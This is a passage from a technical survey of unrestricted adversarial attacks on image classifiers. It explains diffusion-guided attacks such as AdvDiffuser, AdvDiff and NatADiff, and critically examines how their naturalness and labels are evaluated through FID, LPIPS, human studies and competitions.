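*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) loosens the tie to the generator further. Its attack keeps the original photograph and adds the difference between two outputs:

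x' = x + g(z₁) − g(z₂).

Adding g(z₁) − g(z₂) to a photograph leaves it unchanged when z₁ = z₂, so there is no inversion error. The differences also form a richer set than the generator's outputs, with up to 2k dimensions for a code of k entries. The paper argues that changes built this way keep their semantic meaning because both images come from the generator, but the sum need not be an image that the generator could produce. If g(z₁) is a 7 and g(z₂) is a 1 that matches its downstroke, the difference is a horizontal bar. Adding this bar to a 1 in the right place makes a 7, which is natural but has a new label, while adding it to a 0 leaves a stray line across the top.

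## Guiding a diffusion model towards misclassified images

The attacks described so far search for the image with the highest loss that satisfies the constraint. An attacker can instead define a probability distribution that favours suitable images and draw samples from it. This suits diffusion models because they already produce images by sampling, and the attacker can steer every denoising step.

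### From maximising to sampling

Andi Zhang, Mingtian Zhang and Damon Wischik proposed a distribution of this kind in 2024. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, restate it as a product:

p_adv(x' | x, k) ∝ e^(−c·L(x', k)) · e^(−d(x, x')).

Here x is the reference image, d is a distance, c sets the strength of the attack, and ∝ means "proportional to". We write the wrong label as k because t now counts denoising steps. The loss factor is large when the victim gives k a high probability, and with cross-entropy it equals p(k | x') raised to the power c. The distance factor is large when x' is close to x. If x is a photograph of a cat and k is "dog", an ordinary photograph of a dog has a large loss factor but a distance factor near zero, so its density is low unless c is very large.

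Taking logarithms gives

log p_adv(x' | x, k) = −c·L(x', k) − d(x, x') + constant.

The image with the highest density is therefore the one that minimises d(x, x') + c·L(x', k). This is the penalised problem from norm-bounded attacks, with the constant multiplying the loss, as in Carlini and Wagner's version. A sampler draws images in proportion to their density, so its outputs vary and are seldom exactly at the peak. Raising the density to increasing powers concentrates the samples around the peak, so maximising the density is the limit of sampling as the power grows.

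If d is half the squared L2 distance, the closeness factor is a standard Gaussian centred on the photograph x. Its density is highest at x, but, as in the earlier Gaussian example, typical samples lie far from the peak, and they look like the photograph covered in static. An attacker who samples therefore needs a closeness factor whose typical samples look natural. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik replace the Gaussian with a diffusion model that reconstructs the reference image.

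### A one-dimensional example

Suppose an "image" is a single number. The reference is 0, and the closeness factor is a unit Gaussian, e^(−x'²/2). The victim answers "cat" below 3 and "dog" above it, and its loss on "dog" falls by 1 for every unit that x' increases. Then

p_adv ∝ e^(c·x') · e^(−x'²/2) ∝ e^(−(x' − c)²/2).

The attack moves the Gaussian to the right by c and leaves its width unchanged.

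| Shift c | Peak | Samples past the boundary | Average position of those samples | Draws per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13% | 3.28 | 741 |
| 2 | 2 | 16% | 3.53 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 84% | 4.29 | 1.2 |

With a shift of 2, a maximiser returns x' = 2, which the victim still labels "cat", while a sampler succeeds about once in six draws. With a shift of 4, most draws succeed, but the samples' root-mean-square distance from the original rises from 2.2 to 4.1. An attacker who can discard failures therefore gets successes closer to the original by using weak guidance. With no guidance, the successes are samples that the victim happens to misclassify, so they are ordinary test errors if the samples are natural images.

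Cross-entropy loss can't keep falling in a straight line, because it never goes below zero. For a two-label victim classifier with a score of x' − 3 for "dog", the loss on that label is log(1 + e^(3 − x')), which falls almost linearly well below the boundary and is nearly flat well above it. With c = 4, the peak lies at about 2.5, still on the "cat" side, and it reaches the boundary only when c is 6. Cross-entropy guidance weakens as the victim becomes confident in the wrong label, so it overshoots less than the straight-line example suggests.

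### Shifting each denoising step

Computing the density that a diffusion model gives to a particular image is expensive, but drawing a sample only requires the usual denoising steps. At step t, the model draws xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian whose mean μₜ comes from the network and whose variance is σₜ². Zhang, Zhang and Wischik spread the victim's factor evenly over the T steps by raising it to the power 1/T in each. Every step then multiplies a Gaussian by an exponential of the loss, as in the example. If the loss is roughly linear around μₜ, the result is again a Gaussian with the same variance, and its mean is

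μₜ + (c/T) · σₜ² · gₜ, where gₜ = −∇L(x̂₀, k).

The one-dimensional example is the case with one step, a variance of 1 and a slope of 1. For a pixel with σₜ = 0.1 and (c/T)·gₜ = 5, the mean moves by 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, or half a standard deviation. The mean therefore shifts only slightly at steps with little noise, unless the gradient is steep.

The x̂₀ in the formula is the network's current estimate of the finished image, which ACA also computes during inversion. The attack feeds this estimate to the victim classifier because an ordinary classifier is trained on clean images and may respond erratically to noisy ones. The gradient still has to pass back from the estimate to the noisy mixture.

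Finished images follow p_adv only approximately, because the linear approximation of the loss is accurate only near μₜ and the procedure normalises each step separately instead of normalising the whole product once.

### AdvDiffuser: a small attack after every step

*AdvDiffuser* performs the maximisation inside the sampler. After each denoising step, it runs PGD to raise the victim's loss on the true label, within an L2 ball around the denoised image. The ball's radius is proportional to the noise the model adds at that step, so the changes get smaller as sampling proceeds. Later denoising steps tend to remove conspicuous perturbations, and *AdvDiffuser* argues that those that remain will look natural and still fool the victim. The attack computes the loss on the partly noisy image itself, unlike the formula above.

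AdvDiffuser can generate images from scratch, or start from a photograph and protect its main object with a mask:

xₜ₋₁ = m · (the photograph with noise added) + (1 − m) · (the attacked image).

The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. It comes from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions a classifier relies on for a given label. Where m = 0.9, a pixel with value 0.5 in the photograph and 0.8 in the attacked image ends up at 0.53. The object therefore barely changes, and the attack has to alter mostly the background.

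The mask protects the label as long as the victim classifier relies on the labelled object. If the classifier identified sharks by the water around them, the mask would protect the water and leave the shark open to change. The mask would therefore fail on a kind of classifier that an attack should expose.

On a defended ImageNet classifier with 38.1% accuracy under L∞ changes of 4/255, AdvDiffuser left an accuracy of 0.5%. Its average LPIPS distance from the originals was 0.05, compared with 0.24 and 0.34 for two versions of an attack that had won a 2021 competition. On three of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell to between 10% and 12%, from 80% or more under L2 changes of 0.5. (The paper labels these percentages as success rates, but that can't be right, since the figure for an undefended network is 0.27%.)

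For faces generated from scratch, AdvDiffuser reports a success rate of 99.1% for its own attack and 91.1% for Song and colleagues' GAN attack. The 91.1% is also the share of Song and colleagues' adversarial faces that people confirmed. If the 99.1% counts every face that the classifier mislabelled, the two rates measure different things, because only the 91.1% includes a human check.

### AdvDiff: following the victim's gradient

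AdvDiff, which Xuelong Dai, Kaisheng Liang and Bin Xiao introduced in 2024, has no reference image. The attacker picks a true class y and a wrong label k, and the diffusion model generates an image of class y while the victim's gradient pulls it towards k. As Collins and colleagues present it, each step follows the sum

∇ log p(xₜ | y) + s · ∇ log p(k | xₜ),

where s sets the strength of the pull. (In practice, the attack also strengthens the part that depends on y, as image generators usually do.) With cross-entropy, this is the adversarial distribution again. The number s plays the role of c, and "typical of class y" has replaced "close to x".

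The sum relies on y and k being independent once xₜ is known. This is reasonable for a finished image, because the victim's output depends only on the pixels, but doubtful for a noisy mixture that could still become either a cat or a dog. If the mixture becomes a cat, the victim is much less likely to output "dog". The correct second term would therefore be the probability that the victim outputs "dog" given that the finished image shows a cat. AdvDiff uses the probability of "dog" without this condition, which also rises when the mixture moves towards real dogs. Early in the process, the two terms therefore partly oppose each other, and the pull towards "cat" has to be strong enough to outweigh the pull towards real dogs.

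### When guidance only adds a small perturbation

Collins and colleagues found that AdvDiff doesn't find failures beyond the reach of a norm-bounded attack, even though it may generate any image of the class. They generated images with and without the victim's gradient, and the differences were minimal. In their view, the guided image is an ordinary generated image with a norm-bounded perturbation added.

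One possible explanation is that an ordinary classifier misclassifies some images very close to almost every natural image. The diffusion model pulls the sample towards natural images, while the victim's gradient pulls it towards the nearest images that the victim classifies as k. The sample can satisfy both by stopping at one of these nearby misclassified images, without changing what the picture shows.

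The formula for the shifted mean supports the same conclusion. The variance σₜ² is usually the same for every pixel, so the shift is proportional to the gradient. Towards the end of the process, the estimate x̂₀ is almost identical to the image, so the shift is close to the step an L2-bounded attack would take, and few denoising steps remain to undo it.

Collins and colleagues also ran a test in which they averaged the classifier's outputs over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each image, which tends to cancel fine perturbations. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column is the average over eight classifiers other than the surrogate. "Similar" means that the attack chose the wrong label whose name is closest in meaning to the true one, and "random" means that it chose the label at random.

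| Attack | Surrogate | Surrogate, averaged over copies | Other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.4 | 14.5 | 7.3 |
| ACA | 78.8 | 64.2 | 49.6 |
| Plain guidance, random | 99.6 | 35.2 | 31.4 |
| Plain guidance, similar | 99.9 | 65.8 | 38.9 |
| NatADiff, random | 96.9 | 85.7 | 51.8 |
| NatADiff, similar | 99.3 | 96.6 | 64.3 |

With a random wrong label, plain guidance loses almost two thirds of its successes on the surrogate once the classifier receives several copies. This would be expected if a fine perturbation had caused those successes.

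The remaining third probably has little to do with the attack. Other classifiers mislabel about a third of these images whichever surrogate supplied the gradient (31.4% for ResNet-50, 34.5% for Inception-v3 and 34.2% for a vision transformer). They mislabel only 5.7% of the photographs in the comparison, so presumably many of the generated images are hard to classify to begin with or don't show the requested class properly. Success rates for images made from scratch should therefore be compared with the error rate on unguided images from the same generator, not on photographs.

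Dropping the distance limit thus allows new kinds of error but does not steer the search towards them. If a small perturbation is the easiest way to lower the loss, an attack with a looser constraint will tend to use one too, so a test based on that attack mostly measures the weakness that norm-bounded attacks already measure.

### NatADiff: steering towards the boundary between classes

Collins and colleagues wanted to generate images like the ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong. These mistakes often come from context. ResNet-50 labels a photograph of a school bus beside banks of snow as a snowplow, and one of a snail with a dark shadow as a cockroach. Their attack, NatADiff, changes the denoising step in three ways.

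The attack first weakens the signal that leads to fine perturbations. The victim classifier scores several transformed copies of x̂₀, and the attack averages these scores before computing the gradient. A perturbation that works only for an exact arrangement of pixels contributes little to the average, while a visible feature of the wrong class contributes to the score of every copy.

It then uses the diffusion model's own knowledge of the wrong class. Let n be the network's noise estimate without a prompt. Let v_y be the change in this estimate when the prompt names the true class, and v_both the change when the prompt names both classes, as in "banana and burger". NatADiff replaces the noise estimate with

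n + (1 − μ)·ω·v_y + μ·ρ·v_both − s·√(1 − aₜ)·g,

where g is the averaged gradient of the log-probability of k, rescaled to length 1, and ω, ρ and s set the strengths of the three terms. The number μ, between 0 and 1, determines how far the sample moves from pictures of the true class towards pictures that combine the two. With μ = 0, only the victim's gradient pulls the image towards the wrong class.

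Finally, NatADiff repeats some of the steps several times, adding noise back to the partly denoised image and denoising it again so that the network can repair damage done by the guidance.

In the table above, NatADiff fools other classifiers more often than plain guidance does, by about 20 percentage points with random labels and 25 with similar ones. Both use the same diffusion model, so generator quality shouldn't account for much of the gap. NatADiff also keeps most of its successes when the classifier averages over transformed copies of an image, though this is partly because the attack itself averages over such copies.

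With random labels, removing the push towards both classes (μ = 0) lowers the success rate on other classifiers from 51.8% to 46.7%, while leaving out the transformed copies lowers it to 42.4%. This push, which gives the method its theoretical motivation, therefore adds about five points at the strength Collins and colleagues chose. At μ = 0.5, the highest strength they tried, the success rate rises to 65.9%, but some images then actually show the wrong class.

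Collins and colleagues tested whether the images resemble natural mistakes by measuring their FID (lower means more similar) to ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The next table also gives the images' FID to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Images | FID to ImageNet | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| ACA | 65.0 | 77.9 |
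| Plain guidance, random | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Plain guidance, similar | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar | 51.4 | 95.9 |

With random labels, NatADiff's images are much closer to ImageNet-A than those from plain guidance, but with similar labels, which transfer best, they are no closer. Most of the improvement remains without the push towards both classes (μ = 0), when the FID to ImageNet-A is 78.9.

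ACA does about as well as the better version of NatADiff, although it isn't designed to imitate natural mistakes. Collins and colleagues attribute this to ACA's starting photographs, which they say are already close to ImageNet-A. Their own figure for those photographs is 94.7, so this can't be the reason. ACA and the random version of NatADiff both move away from ordinary ImageNet photographs as they approach ImageNet-A, and image defects might account for part of that movement. FID alone can't distinguish the effect of defects from that of misleading context.

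### Guidance from queries alone

The attacks above need the gradient of the victim or a surrogate. Chen, Cheng and colleagues estimate it from the victim's probabilities instead. Let S(x) be the log-probability of the wrong label that currently ranks highest. Their most effective version tries random directions u and computes

ĝ = average of [(S(x + ηu) − S(x)) / η] · u,

where η is a small step. The bracket is the rate at which S rises along u, so directions that help the attack count for more. Suppose the true gradient is (3, −1). A trial along (1, 2) finds a rate of 1 and contributes (1, 2), while a trial along (2, −1) finds a rate of 7 and contributes (14, −7). Their average, (7.5, −2.5), points along the true gradient. It does so exactly because the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, whereas random directions give only a rough match.

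The attack inverts a photograph partway, then denoises it step by step. After each step, it moves every entry of the compressed image slightly in the direction of the sign of ĝ. Chen, Cheng and colleagues use denoising that adds no random noise, so σₜ² is zero and the formula for the shifted mean, taken literally, would give no shift. They take the direction from the formula and set the size of the shift separately, so in practice their attack is a search and doesn't sample from the adversarial distribution.

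They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven victims. For the transfer attacks in the table, accuracy is also an average over surrogates.

| Attack | Average accuracy left (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 57.8 |
| ACA, transfer | 38.6 | 64.8 |
| NatADiff, transfer | 34.3 | 66.1 |
| APA-GC, transfer | 17.7 | 72.0 |
| 360 queries | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| 720 queries | 12.1 | 59.6 |
| 720 queries and strong class guidance | 6.1 | 67.4 |

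APA-GC, which combines gradients from several diffusion steps, is the strongest of the transfer attacks but has the worst FID of the unrestricted ones. ACA reaches 64.8, so the FID gap of 59.6 to 72.0 overstates the usual difference in quality. The new attack also has the advantage of querying the victim model, and with only 360 queries it does slightly worse than APA-GC. Queries help most clearly against defended models, because they let the attacker adapt directly to the defence. On four adversarially trained classifiers, the new attack reduced average accuracy to 9.6% with 720 queries, compared with 16.5% for APA-GC.

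Spreading the queries over the denoising steps also works better than using them all on the starting code. With the same number of queries, spreading them reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 21.8%, compared with 34.5% when they were all used on the starting code, where each query required running all the remaining steps. Part of the gain comes from a looser constraint, since the attack may make a new change of the full allowed size after every step.

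### What the class guidance contributes

The method in the last row of the results table also pushes the image towards the competing class. At every step, Chen, Cheng and colleagues find the wrong label that currently ranks highest, compute how the network's noise estimate changes when the prompt names that class, and add a multiple of this change. NatADiff does something similar with a prompt that names both classes.

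On photographs, class guidance has little effect on its own. In a test at moderate strength, it left ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy, whereas the query-based changes left 20.8% and the two together left 14.2%. In a toy problem with two-dimensional points in place of images, class guidance was the more effective of the two. The query-based changes alone fooled the victim in 10% of runs, because each denoising step pulled the point back towards its own class. Adding class guidance raised this to 100%.

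The contrast fits the explanation that Collins and colleagues gave for plain guidance. In the toy problem, a point has to move into the region of another class, whereas an attack on a photograph can change thousands of entries slightly and so alter the victim model's prediction while the picture still shows the same thing. Chen, Cheng and colleagues report that their attack mostly alters fine textures, such as a licence plate or the ground. These changes are not strictly norm-bounded, but the errors they expose may be closer to those caused by norm-bounded perturbations than the word "unrestricted" suggests.

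### Whether the images keep their label

None of these formulas includes the condition o(x') = y, so only closeness to a photograph, or the instruction to generate a cat, keeps the sample from becoming an image of a real dog.

In the one-dimensional example, the risk grows with the strength of the guidance. Suppose people also see a dog once x' exceeds 5, so that the victim is wrong only between 3 and 5. With a shift of 2, about 0.9% of the samples that the victim labels "dog" are dogs. With a shift of 4, it is 19%. The measured success rate rises from 16% to 84%, but the share of samples that are genuine errors rises only from 16% to 68%. With a shift of 6, almost every sample gets the label "dog", but 84% of all samples are dogs, so the share of genuine errors falls back to about 16%.

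NatADiff behaves like this when μ is large. Some images then contain objects from both classes, and in others the wrong class replaces the true one. Collins and colleagues kept μ at 0.2 for this reason. They also asked 22 people to judge 60 images each from 148 easily recognised classes. People saw the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%. Even if every image without its true class had fooled all the other classifiers, subtracting those 9 points would leave a success rate of about 43% for random labels, still above the 31% of plain guidance. Changed labels therefore can't explain most of NatADiff's advantage, at least for easy classes.

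Chen, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their class guidance, when strong, can introduce features of the competing class. This concern applies to the guided version, which leaves 6.1% accuracy, but not to the unguided version, which leaves 12.1%. As an alternative, they search for a small change to the numbers that represent the original prompt. With 60 queries per step for the image itself, this lowers accuracy from 21.3% to 15.4% and raises FID only from 59.4 to 60.1. They didn't have people label the results, and a small rise in FID doesn't guarantee that the images still match their labels, because clean pictures of another ImageNet class could also score well.

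The constraint can also be a written instruction. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* takes this approach, which needs no photograph. In the product formula, the probability of an image given the instruction replaces the closeness factor. If the instruction is "a tiger in the snow", any such picture is acceptable, and the instruction determines the correct label if the generator follows it. But the instruction doesn't specify how much of the tiger must be visible, or whether another animal may stand beside it, so an attack can produce images whose correct label is open to dispute.

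### Training on sampled images

Sampling also suggests a different kind of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues minimise the loss on the worst allowed image. A defender with an adversarial distribution could minimise the average loss over its samples:

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of E[L(θ, x', y)], with x' drawn from p_adv.

The defender then trains on a variety of images instead of one local maximum, but the average loss can be low even when the classifier fails badly on a few of them. If 1% of the samples have a loss of 5 and the rest have a loss near 0, the average is only about 0.05. Changed labels do more harm here than in an attack, because every generated dog labelled "cat" trains the classifier to make a mistake.

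AdvDiffuser's training experiments on CIFAR-10 give some idea of what to expect, although its samples come from running PGD inside the denoising process and only loosely resemble samples from p_adv. The table compares the accuracies from these experiments, in per cent, with those of a network trained against L2 perturbations.

| Trained on | No attack | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Recolouring | LPIPS attack | Bending |
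|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photographs | 81.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 39.0 | 35.6 | 1.5 |
| Images made from scratch | 61.2 | 22.8 | 25.4 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 6.8 |
| L2 perturbations | 90.2 | 33.4 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Both networks trained on diffusion images resist the LPIPS attack about a third of the time, while the network trained on L2 perturbations fails completely. They do worse against both norm-bounded attacks, and none of the three resists bending well. The network trained on images made from scratch also misclassifies 39% of clean images. AdvDiffuser's changes are small and mostly outside the main object, which may be why training on altered photographs helps little against attacks that bend the object itself.

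## Checking whether the results are natural and correctly labelled

An attack that searches under a proxy may return images that satisfy the proxy but not the real constraints, so someone still has to look at them to check that they are natural (x' ∈ N) and correctly labelled (o(x') = y). Many papers skip this step. Papers usually emphasise the attack success rate, which Guo, Qian and colleagues define in their survey as the percentage of adversarial examples that cause a misclassification. This rate doesn't depend on what the images look like or show, so an attack that returned static for every photograph could score close to 100%.

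### Validated success

A more informative figure is validated success, the share of all attempts that fool the classifier, keep the true label and pass as natural. Suppose two attacks produce only images that pass as natural. The first fools a model on 90% of photographs, but people confirm the label on only 60% of those successes, so its validated success is 54%. The second fools the model on 70% of photographs and people confirm 95% of the labels, so its validated success is 66.5%. The second attack is 12.5 points better on this measure, although its raw success rate is 20 points lower.

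These scores cover only the label. To assess naturalness as well, researchers need both judgements on the same image, because separate averages don't show how many images pass both checks. Of the first attack's 90 images, 54 pass the label check. If people find 70% of the 90 natural, which is 63 images, anywhere from 27 to 54 could pass both.

Dunn and colleagues used separate crowdsourcing tasks to check labels and naturalness. For untargeted attacks on a certified MNIST classifier, workers confirmed that 80% of the images that had fooled it showed the requested digit. In the other task, each worker saw ten images and picked the one most likely to be artificial. They found the generated digit about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If workers recognised some generated digits as artificial and guessed on the rest, they recognised about 44%. Between 36% and 56% of the images would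 then have both the right label and a convincing look.

All these percentages cover only the generated images that fooled the classifier. As with Song and colleagues' labelling results, validated success is the percentage multiplied by the share of attempts that fooled the classifier.

Dunn and colleagues also collected the same classifier's errors on images from an ordinary generator, which had not been trained to fool it. These errors were much rarer, and workers confirmed only 66% of the images' intended labels, which fits the earlier example of the generator that sometimes draws the wrong digit.

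### What the automatic measures miss

Human judgements cost money, so most papers report computed scores instead. The commonest is FID, which runs two sets of images through a classifier, records a list of features for each image, and compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s is the standard deviation.

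FID compares sets of images, so it can't show whether a particular image is natural. Suppose that one feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over clean photographs. An attack that shifts this feature by 0.5 in every image gets an FID of 0.25. An attack that ruins one image in 100 by shifting the feature by 5, and leaves the rest unchanged, gets about 0.016. The second attack gets a much better FID, even though it is the only one that ruins an image.

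FID can't detect wrong labels either. If an attack shuffled a collection of photographs, replacing each with a different one, the two sets would be identical and FID would be 0, although nearly every label would be wrong. It also can't distinguish misleading context from image defects, as NatADiff's results showed.

FID also rises when there are few images. For example, an attack's images might follow exactly the same distribution as the clean ones, with 1,000 independent features that each have a variance of 1. A sample of 241 images can vary in at most 240 directions, so its estimated covariance is zero in the other 760, and each of those adds 1 to the FID. The attack's FID is therefore at least 760, even though the distributions are identical. With 2,735 images, it is roughly 100. Real features are correlated, which makes the error smaller, but attacks can be safely compared only if their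 FIDs are computed from the same number of images.

LPIPS can score a single image, but it needs the original for comparison and measures only how much the image has changed. The recoloured cat therefore gets a large distance although it looks natural, and an image with a few bright specks added to the sky gets a small distance although the specks look wrong. SSIM and PSNR have the same limitation.

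No-reference quality scores rate how clean an image looks without comparing it to a reference, so a sharp photograph of a dog scores well even if its intended label is "cat". Altered images can even score higher than real photographs, as they did in ACA's results.

### Building a human study

Workers need separate questions about an image's label and its realism, since an image can be realistic but show the wrong animal, or show the right animal but be crudely drawn. The label question also needs an option to reject the image, because workers who must choose between "cat" and "dog" will confirm the label of pure static about half the time.

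Several people should judge each image, and the rule for combining their answers matters as much as the number of raters. If each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing the right label, a majority of five is right 94% of the time, but all five are right only 33% of the time. The same images could therefore have a validated score of 94% or 33%, depending on the rule.

Raters also shouldn't see the original when they name the object. Someone who has just seen a photograph of a snail will recognise the snail in a smeared copy that would puzzle anyone else. A side-by-side comparison instead measures how visible the change is.

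Every study should include unaltered photographs as controls. *SCOOTER* reports six studies, one for each of six attacks, in which people rated images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The unaltered photographs averaged 1.03 in the study of the most conspicuous attack and 0.59 in the study of the subtlest. People who suspect that any image might be fake give lower ratings to real ones too, so an attack's rating means little without the controls' rating from the same study.

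The same team also screened its raters, who had to read five colour-blindness plates and pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had edited these images by hand to avoid favouring any attack. Each rater then judged 50 unaltered and 50 attacked images, assigned at random, plus six attention checks, such as a picture with a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Of the 128 people invited to the first study, 74 gave usable ratings. Many participants missed the option for seeing no digit in the colour test, which suggests that some of those who failed were careless rather than colour-blind.

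To claim that people rate real and altered images practically the same on average, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than some limit in either direction. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, especially in a small study. If real images score 0.3 points higher with a standard error of 0.2, the difference isn't significant, but the true gap could easily be 0.6. *SCOOTER* set the equivalence limit at 0.2 points, based on how much the rating of unaltered photographs varied in simulated studies of 50 people. A measured gap of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05 would pass.

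### Six attacks judged by people and by formulas

None of the six attacks passed. SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool change colours, and SemanticAdv does so by shifting the hue and saturation of the whole picture. DiffAttack, ACA and AdvPP use diffusion models. AdvPP is the sampling method of Zhang, Zhang and Wischik. The attacked classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In the table, the rating gap is the average rating of unaltered images minus that of attacked ones. The Fréchet distance uses the FID formula with features from a newer network, and the kernel distance compares the same features in another way. Lower is better in the last three columns.

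| Attack | Fooled the victim (%) | Rating gap | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1 | 1.11 | 1,865 | 0.049 |
| ACA | 42.8 | 1.87 | 793 | 0.235 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2 | 1.98 | 1,329 | 0.041 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | 2.39 | 696 | 0.408 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | 2.59 | 548 | 0.074 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | 2.72 | 147 | 0.067 |

Natural Color Fool had the highest success rate against the classifier, but people were least likely to take its images for natural ones. Its 92.2% success rate would fall sharply if it counted only images that people had judged natural and correctly labelled. The classifier was a robust one that small changes seldom fool, which probably made the images from all six attacks look less natural than usual.

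The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks almost in reverse order of the human ratings, which *SCOOTER* takes as evidence against such measures. The sample-size effect probably explains part of the reversal. There were 2,966 starting photographs, so AdvPP supplied about 241 successful images and Natural Color Fool about 2,735, and the two attacks with the fewest images have the worst Fréchet distances. The usual estimate of the kernel distance doesn't have this bias, and it puts SemanticAdv and AdvPP at the top. But it still ranks ACA fifth, whereas people ranked ACA second.

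Measures that compare each image with its original did little better. TOPIQ was the most consistent of the 15, but its rank correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

The team also tried GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, as the judge. It gave positive ratings to 96% of the unaltered photographs and negative ratings to about 90% of the images from four of the attacks, but to only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's. People rated AdvPP's images −0.52 on average, while GPT-4o rated them +0.50. Judging every image from an attack with GPT-4o would cost about $4.90 at most, compared with about £215 for a human study, so it makes sense as a first screen to find attacks that need more work. Attacks that pass the screen still need human raters.

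These studies tested only whether an image looked modified, not whether its label was correct, although the team's own definition of an unrestricted example includes a label condition. This omission matters most for ACA, because the team found that ACA's images only vaguely resembled the originals and often showed the main object abstractly. Average results also reveal little about the best images, so an attacker who needs just one convincing image could pick it from a set that fails as a whole.

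### Bird or bicycle: the 2018 contest

In the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, one confident mistake by the classifier on an unambiguous image is enough to break a defence, so much of the proposal deals with deciding which images are unambiguous. At least three people would judge whether each submitted image contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. They could choose "definitely yes" only if they were also confident that no other rater would guess "no". An image would count only if every rater was certain that it showed one of the two and certain that it didn't show the other.

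The bird or bicycle also had to be complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill at least half the picture. The rules excluded paintings, toys and sculptures but allowed photorealistic renderings. A defender who still found an image ambiguous could appeal to a review board.

These rules enforce the label far more strictly than naturalness. Nobody asks the raters whether the picture looks manipulated, so a photograph of a bird under a layer of coloured noise would count as long as it was unmistakably a bird. Models are allowed to abstain on any strange image, which balances this leniency.

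Before opening the contest, Brown and colleagues ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: pixel changes within an L∞ bound, a grid of rotations and shifts, and a small set of images from an attack that uses only the predicted label. They warned that a useless defence could beat fixed attacks, and showed this by building one that added random noise to the image and returned only the predicted label. This stopped both pixel attacks, the first and the third.

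On the leaderboard in Brown and colleagues' code repository, an undefended ResNet scored 92.2% against the rotations and shifts but only 1.6% and 4.0% against the pixel attacks. All these scores allow the model to abstain on a fifth of the images. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% in every column. According to an April 2020 note in a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, a software index, the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. The code was last changed in September 2020, so the contest seems never to have opened. The 100% entry was therefore apparently tested only against three attacks chosen in advance, and not against people who could submit any image of a bird or bicycle.

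### The 2021 ImageNet competition

A later competition tested the attackers instead, and did reach the stage of human judging. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe three rounds of 5,000 photographs each, all of which the target models had labelled correctly. A formula ranked the entries in the first two rounds:

score = 100 · A · √(1 − min(FID, 200)/200) · √(1 − 2(ℓ − 0.2)).

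Here A is the share of images that fooled the models, and ℓ is the LPIPS distance, clipped to the range 0.2 to 0.7. With A = 0.8, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS distance of 0.3, an entry scores about 62. The organisers included LPIPS because FID alone would not have stopped contestants from submitting unrelated pictures from the internet, the same problem as with the dog photograph.

In the final round, five people compared each successful image with its original. If a majority thought the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise, its score was its average quality mark divided by 5. The published scale lists level 1 as the best quality, but the formula gives more points for higher marks, so the annotators presumably reversed the scale. The winning team, AdvRandom, scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000 points, or 44%. This percentage is similar to a validated success rate, except that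 a poor image gets partial credit instead of failing.

Human judging changed the order. GoodAdv ranked fourth among the eventual top five on the second-round machine score but came second overall, with 2,114 points. Chen, Mao and colleagues credit the good visual quality of its images. However, the winning team's figures, printed in the same paper, give an average quality of 2.85 for the winner and 2.3 for GoodAdv, where quality is the final score divided by the product of 1,000 and the success rate. These figures imply that about 78% of the winner's final images fooled the classifiers, compared with about 92% of GoodAdv's. If they are right, GoodAdv owed its place to fooling the classifiers more often rather than to image quality.

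The winning attack was norm-bounded, even though contestants were free to recolour, bend or redraw the photographs. For each photograph, the team tried L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 64/255 and stopped at the smallest that also worked on a separate set of models. The scoring helps explain why this approach won. Annotators saw both versions and gave the top mark to images that were basically the same as the original, so even a beautiful photograph would have lost points if it was visibly different.

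*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), the winning team's later paper, reports 1,559 competing teams. That figure must include teams that only registered, since Chen, Mao and colleagues evaluated submissions from about a hundred teams.

### Photographs that nobody altered

ImageNet-A contains only real photographs, so there is no need to check whether its images are natural. Its collectors did not use optimisation to produce the images. They searched the web for pictures of ImageNet classes and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

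As with generated digits, the labels still need checking, because selecting photographs on which a classifier disagrees with the web tag also selects photographs whose tag is wrong.

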